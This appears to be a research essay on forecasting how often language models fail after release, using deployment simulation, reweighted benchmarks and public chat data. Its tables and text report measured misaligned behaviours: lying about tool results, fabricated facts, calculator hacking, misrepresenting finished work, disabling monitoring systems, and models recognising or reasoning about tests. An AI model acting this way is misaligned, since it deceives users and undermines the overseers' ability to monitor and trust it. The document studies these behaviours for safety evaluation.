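A developer could instead train a classifier to tell benchmark prompts from traffic. Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that prompt $x$ came from traffic, after training on $n_p$ traffic prompts and $n_q$ benchmark prompts. The importance weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{n_q}{n_p} \cdot \frac{s(x)}{1 - s(x)}$$

In the equal-thirds example, ordinary prompts make up 90% of traffic and a third of the benchmark. If the two samples are the same size, a perfect classifier would therefore give an ordinary prompt a 73% probability of coming from traffic. The formula converts this to a weight of 2.7, the same as before, without requiring anyone to know how the benchmark's makers chose their prompts.

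The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, particularly near 0 and 1. A prompt with a probability of 99.9% gets a weight of 999, while one with 99.99% gets a weight of 9,999. Many weights will be extreme if the classifier can easily separate the two samples, and Williams and colleagues found that a language model can separate them for many existing tests. The classifier might also rely on differences unrelated to whether the model will fail, such as the format of an exam question.

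Most importantly, the developer must already have a representative sample of traffic, which would be enough to estimate the deployment risk directly. Bertail and colleagues say that most methods for estimating weights share this requirement, and that the reweighted data then mainly enlarge the target sample.

The classifier could be more useful to people outside the company. A developer could train it on private traffic and publish only the resulting weight for each prompt in a public benchmark. Outside researchers could then estimate the deployment risk of other models without seeing any conversations. They would have to trust that the developer had sampled its traffic fairly, and their estimates would cover only the kinds of prompts in the benchmark.

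## How well do real conversations predict failure rates after release?

Deployment simulation needs no weights because the new model answers a sample of real traffic. Williams and colleagues tested the accuracy of its forecasts on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases. These were the Thinking versions, which reason before answering, of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They also made forecasts from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of chosen prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, so the study shows how much accuracy a developer loses by relying on chosen prompts.

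### Simulating a release

The unreleased model, X, writes the next reply to each conversation prefix sampled from the traffic of a deployed model, Y. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer was not yet tracking. The developer then sets a grading instruction for each kind of failure and measures how often the grader flags a reply. After releasing X, the developer runs the same graders on its real traffic and compares the two rates.

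In the earlier notation, the simulation averages the new model's failure probabilities, $r_X(x)$, over the old model's traffic, $p_Y(x)$, instead of the new model's, $p_X(x)$:

$$\hat{R}_{X \to Y} = \sum_x p_Y(x)\, r_X(x), \qquad R_X = \sum_x p_X(x)\, r_X(x)$$

The forecast is accurate if the old traffic resembles the new traffic and the simulated conditions resemble those in ChatGPT. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, and simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

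Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, hate, extremism and help with violent crime. Eight cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. The last covers replies in which the model's reasoning mentions that it is being evaluated.

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so the forecasts predict how often this grader will flag a reply. If the grader misses some kinds of harassment in both sets, the forecast and the measured rate can agree even though both are too low.

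The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. The team first looked at the outcomes, which came from about 700,000 conversations in March, on 21 April. They therefore made the main forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely in advance.

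### Calibrating chosen prompts on past releases

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the previous one. The second is based on the new model's score on Challenging Prompts, which covers nine of the disallowed-content categories.

| Forecast | Source of prompts | Model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Previous model's traffic | New model |
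| Previous rate | Previous model's traffic | Previous model |
| Challenging Prompts | Earlier failures | New model |

To convert a failure rate on Challenging Prompts into a forecast for production, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

$$\log R = \alpha \log S + \beta$$

Here $S$ is a model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts and $R$ is its failure rate in production. They estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then substituted GPT-5.4's value of $S$.

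This fit is an alternative to reweighting. It lets a developer ignore the biasing function, ω, and learn from past releases how the biased score relates to the real rate. It requires production rates for those releases, so outsiders can use it only if the developer publishes those rates.

The fit works perfectly in a simple case. Suppose the new model is $c$ times as likely as the old one to fail on every prompt. Then both averages change by the same factor:

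$$S_{\text{new}} = \sum_x q(x)\, c\, r_{\text{old}}(x) = c\, S_{\text{old}}, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = \sum_x p(x)\, c\, r_{\text{old}}(x) = c\, R_{\text{old}}$$

If a model's failure rates change evenly across the test set and traffic, the slope $\alpha$ is 1 and the selection bias cancels, however large it is. But models rarely change so evenly. Developers work on the failures they know about, and Challenging Prompts consist of known failures, so a model may improve much more on the set than in traffic. The gap between tests and production can also vary from model to model. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models all did worse in safety tests for AI agents than in comparable production situations, some by much more than others.

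Three past releases are also very few for estimating two parameters. The figures for sexual content show what can go wrong.

| Model | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in production |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 |

Among the first three models, those that did worse on the chosen prompts had fewer failures in production, and the fitted slope is about −1. GPT-5.4 had the worst score of the four models, so its forecast was only 53.9 failures per 100,000, about half the observed rate. The slope for help with violent crime is also negative.

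For non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with other illegal conduct, the slope is a plausible 0.8, but GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the chosen prompts. Since zero has no logarithm, Williams and colleagues added half a failure to every count. The line then forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the observed rate was 11.4. Reweighting would not have helped, because any weighted average of zeros is zero.

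### Predicting the direction of a change

A developer who only wants to know whether a failure will become more or less common doesn't need the fitted line. Williams and colleagues compared each model's Challenging Prompts score with its predecessor's, and did the same with the simulated rates. Nine categories and three changes of model gave 27 cases.

| Change in the production rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
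|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation did better only on large changes. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), argues that large changes are the most important to forecast. That is reasonable, since a change from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000 hardly matters and may be noise. But a developer reading a forecast does not yet know whether the change will be large.

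The simulation's advantage also depends heavily on the extremism category. According to the study's production figures, the rate of extremist content rose 17.9-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, fell 2.5-fold with GPT-5.2 and rose 5.6-fold with GPT-5.4. No model failed any extremism prompt in the chosen set, so the score stayed at zero, and Williams and colleagues counted each unchanged score as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 large changes right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Over all changes, the simulation got 17 of 24 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

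The ties do show a weakness of small sets of chosen prompts. The extremism scores in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card are consistent with a set of 53 prompts, of which GPT-5.5 failed four and GPT-5.4 failed none. A model with a 2% chance of failing each prompt would still pass all 53 about a third of the time. Zero failures on such a set therefore cannot show whether a very rare failure is becoming more common.

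The simulation did not measure extremism well either. For the 17.9-fold rise, its estimates went from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000. Each simulation used roughly 200,000 prefixes, so this is a change from about one flagged reply to two, after subtracting the half failure added to each count. With one fewer flagged reply in the second simulation, the estimates would have tied and the simulation would not have predicted the rise. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

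### Predicting the rate itself

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so if the actual rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of two. Across 20 categories and three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

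The high correlation arises partly because some failures are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The median error is about 1.5-fold with both methods.

Individual categories differ much more. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 observed | Challenging Prompts forecast | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4 observed |
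|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | none | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most accurate for lying about tools, where it forecast a threefold rise almost exactly. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, the misuse of the web browser that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The forecast implied that this behaviour would almost disappear, but its rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real conditions, and say that errors this large limit how reliable the method currently is.

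For the nine categories with all three forecasts, the geometric mean error was about 1.5-fold for the simulation, 1.6-fold for the previous rate and threefold for Challenging Prompts. Challenging Prompts did worse mostly because of non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, the two categories in which GPT-5.4 had no failures on the chosen prompts. In the other seven, the error was 1.4-fold for the simulation and 1.6-fold for Challenging Prompts. Chosen prompts calibrated on past releases were therefore fairly accurate as long as the new model still failed on some of them.

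The simulation's forecasts were too low in eight of the eleven disallowed-content categories. If the simulation is off by the same factor for the old and new models, a developer can cancel the error by multiplying the old model's observed rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, so the corrected forecast would have been 31, closer to the observed 39. Over the nine categories, this correction, calculated after the outcomes were known, would have reduced the typical error only slightly, from 1.48-fold to 1.39-fold.

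### The registered tests

For their formal comparison, Williams and colleagues chose a different measure of error. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ replies and the forecast rate is $\hat{p}$, the penalty is

$$L(\hat{p}) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log \hat{p} + (N-K)\log(1-\hat{p})\right]$$

The penalty is larger when the forecast gave the observed count a lower probability. For each category, the researchers subtracted the simpler forecast's penalty from the simulation's, then averaged the differences. To judge whether the average could be due to chance, they recalculated it for every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the differences. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as much as the actual average.

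The simulation had a lower penalty than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so there was no evidence of an overall gain over assuming that nothing would change. It had a lower penalty than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, and a lower average penalty. Of the 512 possible combinations of signs for the nine differences, 24 favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed result did, which gives p = 0.047.

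The second result is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the analysis changed twice.

| Stage | p-value against previous rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, registered before the team saw outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in its Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting it made them more accurate. It also found that GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous-rate forecast look worse than it was. Both corrections made the team's own method look weaker by comparison. Williams and colleagues say the gain over Challenging Prompts should not be called confirmatory.

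The registered measure also gives most weight to common failures. A threefold error counts a hundred times as much at a rate of 300 per 100,000 as at a rate of 3 per 100,000. Fabricated facts therefore had more than seventy times as much influence on the comparison with the previous rate as extremism did. OpenAI later noted in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise. The test provides little evidence on whether simulation helps predict rare and serious failures.

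Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed. It had a smaller error than a forecast that the previous rate would stay the same in 8 of the 11 categories whose production rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way favours the simulation in the first group, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold there. Still, a forecast of no change can never predict that a new model will be worse, and the simulation did predict this for lying about tools.

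A third registered prediction was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, or about 20 cases in the sample. The audit found none. The statistical claim depends on the assumption that the audit would catch any new behaviour with at least ten cases in the sample. The evidence for this is that the same kind of audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

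### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed its simulation too much to compare them fairly with the outcomes. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI instead simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic and compared the results with the rates it had observed. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. This comparison tests how realistic the simulation is, but it is easier than forecasting because the prompts come from the same release as the outcomes.

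OpenAI also simulates coding work by its own staff. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation indicated that serious unwanted actions, such as disabling monitoring systems, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company, but it gives no figures for the comparison. The GPT-6 Astra card reports a simulation on 54,218 such tasks, in which the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. With so few flags, the simulation is better suited to comparing the two models than to estimating the rate of any one kind of misbehaviour.

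### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to each one. The failure rates estimated from these replies differed from production rates by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for simulations based on recent traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, 63.9% of the predictions were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

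These are good results for old conversations from people who had volunteered to share them. They also give a rough idea of what reweighting could achieve, because the two kinds of simulation tested the same models and differed mainly in where the prompts came from. If weights made WildChat match recent traffic perfectly, we would expect the mean error to fall from about 2.4-fold to about 1.8-fold. Weights on the prompts cannot correct the remaining error, which has other causes.

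Outsiders also lack access to the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read to look for misaligned behaviour. Without it, the mean error for these categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covers five OpenAI models and 19 categories, so its figures are not comparable with those above. In that larger set, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would be compatible with a production rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The errors were much larger for failures related to agents' work, which WildChat's short conversations rarely involve. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user sent only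 a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, a tool that generates artificial test conversations, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This suggests that artificial prompts can sometimes produce much the same ranking as real ones, even if they produce very different failure rates. The agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches the one in deployment, because Sheahan and Carroll had no production data from the other companies. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

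Neither study reweighted WildChat, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to weight public chats to match current use. Some researchers instead remove conversations they consider unrepresentative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on how well models explain their own behaviour, found large families of near-identical automated prompts in WildChat, many from programs that generate images or label data. It kept at most five prompts from any group that began with the same 100 characters. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes of such prompts late in WildChat-4.8M, a newer and larger version, and used only conversations from before September 2024.

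Removing automated prompts is a crude form of reweighting, since it gives most of them a weight of zero. Whether it brings the sample closer to ChatGPT traffic depends on how many automated prompts ChatGPT receives, which outsiders do not know. OpenAI could test the effect by repeating its WildChat comparison with and without these prompts. Only the developers of other models have the production rates needed to run such a test on those models. Williams and colleagues encourage these developers to measure how well public chats predict the safety of their own models.

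## Is deployment traffic a fixed and visible target?

A biasing function compares a sample with a target population, so a developer can't define one without specifying the target. For a safety evaluation before release, the target is the traffic the new model will receive, which nobody has seen yet. Developers use the previous model's traffic instead. This works if they can observe enough of the old traffic and the new traffic resembles it.

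### What developers and outsiders can see

OpenAI sees more of ChatGPT's traffic than anyone else, but Williams and colleagues still left much of it out of their simulations, including Temporary Chats and all Enterprise, API and Codex traffic. If $m$ is the share of traffic that a sample excludes, deployment risk is

$$R = (1-m)\,R_{\text{seen}} + m\,R_{\text{unseen}}$$

The sample estimates only $R_{\text{seen}}$. People may choose a Temporary Chat for requests they would rather not keep on record, which could make the unseen failure rate higher. Business use may be more routine, which could make it lower. Suppose the visible traffic has a failure rate of 0.47%, and the developer has excluded a fifth of all traffic. If the excluded part fails three times as often, the true risk is 0.66%.

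Outsiders have to rely on published statistics. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026, updated 26 October) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes enterprise and Codex use, so OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical tasks.

For the first release of these data, OpenAI had language models classify 100,000 messages from adult users for each month. It published the share of messages on each of seven topics, such as writing, technical help and practical guidance. Other tables separate work from personal use, and requests for information from requests to carry out a task. OpenAI also added random noise to the figures so that they reveal very little about any single message.

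These shares are too coarse to weight a safety benchmark. The writing category includes both cover letters and extremist propaganda, and no column in the release shows whether a request was risky or a reply harmful. The monthly sample is also small for measuring rare failures. At the rates Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, 100,000 replies would include about 63 cases of harassment and five of extremism.

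Anthropic (2026) gives more detail in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its model Claude. This edition tracks use by the hour and sorts conversations into more than 30 kinds of output, such as recipes, explanations and apps. Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, by the kind of work, who did it and whether it succeeded. A November 2026 study of research use found that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). These statistics describe tasks, and an agent can complete a task successfully while doing harm.

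In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation non-profit METR, study its usage data using their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that Claude answered the questions for each conversation in a sample, and that the researchers saw only the resulting categories and their sizes. An evaluator could use such a system to estimate how often people make dangerous requests, which can't be determined from OpenAI's topic shares.

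The answers would still be incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each group's sample of about 250,000 conversations included no Team, Enterprise or API customers, and the system dropped categories with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic also withheld details of how users had bypassed Claude's safeguards. In each study, it redacted or removed categories holding between 3% and 4.3% of conversations. That loss is small for most research, but many of the failure rates that safety evaluators want to measure are well below 1%. Anthropic also warns that if a question forces Claude to name a problem in every conversation, the results will overstate how often problems occur.

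Outsiders depend on volunteers to read whole conversations. The newer version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its non-toxic release excludes conversations flagged as toxic, as *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) notes. The biasing function is therefore zero for the conversations a safety evaluator would most want to keep. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) uses complete chat histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and academics will be able to apply for access to part of the collection. WildChat's users agreed to release their chats before typing anything, whereas most of the donated messages presumably predate the decision to share them, though the donors still chose whether to take part.

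### How much traffic changes between releases

Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates using GPT-5.2 conversations held between 11 December and 31 January. They measured the actual rates between 12 and 26 March, so the prompts were on average about ten weeks older than the traffic they represented. To measure the effect of this gap, they also simulated GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic after release.

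Write $r(X \to Y)$ for model X's simulated failure rate on prefixes from model Y's traffic, and $r(X)$ for its rate in production. The forecast error is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

| Comparison | What differs | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ with $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ | The prefixes | Change in traffic |
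| $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ with $r(5.4)$ | Simulation or real use | Mismatch of environment |
| $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ with $r(5.4)$ | Both | Full forecast error |

The two sources of error can partly cancel, because one may raise a forecast while the other lowers it. In this test, environment mismatch caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must have accounted for at least an eightfold error in that category. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, and have since fixed it.

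This is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation but can't stop their users from changing. But the test covers only one model change, between two versions of the same product. The figure of 2.5 is also imprecise, because some simulated rates, such as the one for extremism, are based on only about two flagged replies. Chance alone could easily produce a 2.5-fold difference between counts that small.

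Failure rates also varied while a single model was in service. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates during the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive deployments. Above the 75th percentile, however, the changes between deployments were larger.

Some of the weekly variation has causes other than users. OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model) and made other adjustments during the same periods. Chance also contributes. The GPT-5 sample spread about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, so a failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear only once or twice in an average week.

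Williams and colleagues used long sampling windows to cover a broad range of traffic and guard against seasonal effects. They now think that using only the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. But a very short window is also risky, because traffic changes from day to day. In Anthropic's daily figures, the personal share of chats rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. If a model had a fault that appeared only in tax conversations, a simulation based on traffic from 14 April would overstate the fault's rate in May about eightfold.

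Slower trends matter less from one release to the next, but they add up. *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* (Fuqua School of Business) reports that the share of consumer ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% between June 2024 and June 2025. A failure that occurred only in those messages would have become about 1.4 times as common in that year, even if the model had stayed the same. At that pace, the increase over ten weeks would be less than 10%. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share continued to fall until December 2025. On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of use in the three months to February 2026, according to The Decoder.

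*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) treats such movements as a type of covariate shift, since only the prompts change. Reweighting could correct for this if the developer knew the new mix of prompts, but before a release they can only extrapolate from the old mix.

### Changes that a release causes

A developer can watch gradual trends up to the day of a release, but it can't observe how people will react to a model they haven't used, and new features attract new requests. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of ChatGPT messages that involve images and other media has risen to 7.8% since the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. OpenAI also says this share had been rising throughout the year, so the release may explain only part of the increase. Whatever the cause, a simulation based on earlier traffic would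 contain too few of these requests.

People also use different products differently, even for the same task. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. If users move from chat to an agent, prefixes from their old chats won't represent the new sessions well, even if they still want the same blog posts. Users may also learn over time. The Decoder reports that people who have used Claude for longer get better results, although those who got poor results may have stopped using it.

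Attackers have a particular reason to adapt. In the invented traffic from the earlier examples, 1% of prompts are dangerous, and the model fails on 20% of them. Suppose one fifth of the dangerous prompts use a wording that always makes the model fail, and the rest never do. If half of the unsuccessful attackers learn that wording, the failure rate on dangerous prompts rises to 60% and deployment risk rises from 0.47% to 0.87%, even though the model's failure probability for each prompt is unchanged. A simulation based on traffic from before this change would still forecast 0.47%.

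*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes being predicted, such as traffic forecasts that lead drivers to take other roads. Its framework replaces the fixed data distribution with one that depends on the model in use. Model X's deployment risk is an average over $p_X(x)$, the traffic that X attracts, and releasing a different model could change that traffic. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the framework includes strategic classification, where people adapt to a model to get the result they want. Attackers who search for a working jailbreak adapt to the model in much the same way.

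Some changes in traffic come from the model and others from outside events. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the framework to cover both. The distinction matters for safety forecasts because a developer can measure outside trends on the old model's traffic but must let people use the new model to measure how they react to it. It could first release the new model to a small random group of users and sample their traffic. This sample would reveal many new uses but could miss changes that need a larger audience, such as a jailbreak that spreads online.

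### Traffic from agents

Old chats are probably least representative of agents' work. Anthropic says chat transcripts no longer fully show how people use AI, because more and more Claude sessions are long tasks that the model carries out with tools.

Sheahan and Carroll looked at this gap when they used WildChat to forecast failure rates in ChatGPT. They identified six categories as most relevant to agents: fabricating facts, lying about tools, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, and calculator hacking. Multiplicative errors were about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others.

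The size of the gap is uncertain. Across all the WildChat forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, and the mean error across eight misalignment categories, including these six, was 3.6-fold. These results are compatible with a 37-fold gap only if a few extreme cases dominate the average or the figures measure error differently.

A likelihood-based measure also showed significantly larger errors for the six categories, but it gives more weight to common failures, and four of the six were more common in GPT-5.4's traffic than any type of disallowed content. However, the comparison may understate the problem for agents, because the production rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex. Williams and colleagues say researchers would need to test separately whether public data can predict failures in agentic settings.

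An agent also produces much of its own input. Williams and colleagues note that a typical session can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which read or change files and other systems outside the conversation. Each call's result becomes part of the context for the next, so two models that start with the same request may soon be working in different contexts. This makes $p_X$ depend on the model even if users don't change their behavior. This is also true of chat, to a lesser degree, because every prefix after the opening message contains the earlier model's replies.

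### What a forecast from past traffic covers

Williams and colleagues advise readers to treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. Such a forecast estimates how often the new model would have failed if it had answered a sample of the messages sent to the old model. It can cover new behaviour, such as calculator hacking, as long as the messages that trigger it are common enough in the old traffic.

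The forecast does not cover traffic that the sample excluded or requests that people will make only after the release. Williams and colleagues list possible causes of such requests, including new applications, world events and tools from other companies. They add that a change in privacy rules could alter which conversations a developer can sample, even if users behave as before.

Even a small amount of new traffic can matter when failures are rare. Suppose a new feature attracted 1% of all traffic, and 7% of the replies there broke OpenAI's policy on sexual content. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall violation rate would be about 0.14%, twice the forecast of 0.07%, even if the forecast was right for every existing use. Testing the feature on chosen prompts before release could give the developer a rough estimate of its failure rate, but the developer would still have to guess its share of traffic.

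## Can test prompts stand in for user prompts when models can tell them apart?

Reweighting treats each benchmark prompt as a stand-in for user prompts of the same kind. This assumption is harder to justify when a model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it can tell it is in a test or says it believes it is. If a model can easily tell test prompts from user prompts, few test prompts resemble user traffic, and those few must receive nearly all the weight. If the model also behaves differently once it recognises a test, even perfect weights will give the wrong estimate.

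### How easily models recognise tests

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) credits the term "evaluation awareness" to *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025). Needham and colleagues asked leading models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models did much better than chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), but this doesn't show that models act on what they recognise.

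Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. For detection, a separate copy of the model read a whole exchange and labelled it as a test or real traffic. One monitor searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and another looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model is overseen or graded. They applied these measures to real ChatGPT conversations, a deployment simulation and traditional evaluations. The evaluations included alignment tests for scheming and cheating on tasks, as well as tests of mathematics, coding and question answering.

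| Measure | Production traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the exchange a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in production mostly involved users who were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. In the simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.4 would state that it was in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2, and the observed rate was 2.2.

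Stated awareness is not always much rarer in real conversations than in benchmarks. Donnelly and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B on several datasets and had a judge look for reasoning that someone intended to evaluate it. The judge found such reasoning in 14.0% of replies to HarmBench and 7.5% of replies to StrongREJECT, both benchmarks of harmful requests, and in 9.5% of replies to real user prompts from WildChat. Donnelly and colleagues point out that many WildChat prompts resemble jailbreak tests, which may explain the high figure.

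### How many test items would count

Suppose a developer has 10,000 test items and wants to weight them to match real traffic on the detector's label. Even in the group of evaluations it recognised least often, the detector labelled only 1.1% as production. At that rate, 110 of the 10,000 items would be labelled production. The detector labelled 94.6% of real traffic as production, so those 110 items must carry 94.6% of the weight, and the other 9,890 share the remaining 5.4%.

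The effective sample size shows how much precision this costs. Let the weights $w_i$ add up to one, and suppose that the items' results are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, while an equally weighted average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ items has variance $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

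If all items with the same label get the same weight, the result is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.9462^2}{110} + \dfrac{0.0538^2}{9{,}890}} \approx 123$$

The developer would have run 10,000 tests for the precision of about 123.

More detailed weights can only lower this number. A developer who also wanted to match the topics and languages in traffic would have to give some of the 110 items more weight than others. For a group of $m$ items with total weight $W$,

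$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i^2 = \frac{W^2}{m} + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w_i - \frac{W}{m}\right)^2$$

The last term is zero if the weights within the group are equal and is positive otherwise, so any further matching raises the sum of squares and reduces the effective sample size. For example, if only half of the 110 items resembled traffic closely enough to get any weight, the 10,000 tests would have an effective sample size of about 61.

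A sample this small can't measure the failure rates that OpenAI forecasts, many of which are below 0.1%. If the model passed all 110 items, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on such prompts was below about 2.7%. Getting an effective sample of 10,000 would take more than 800,000 test items. In the groups where the detector labelled every exchange a test, no weights could correct the sample, because 94.6% of traffic would have no counterpart in it.

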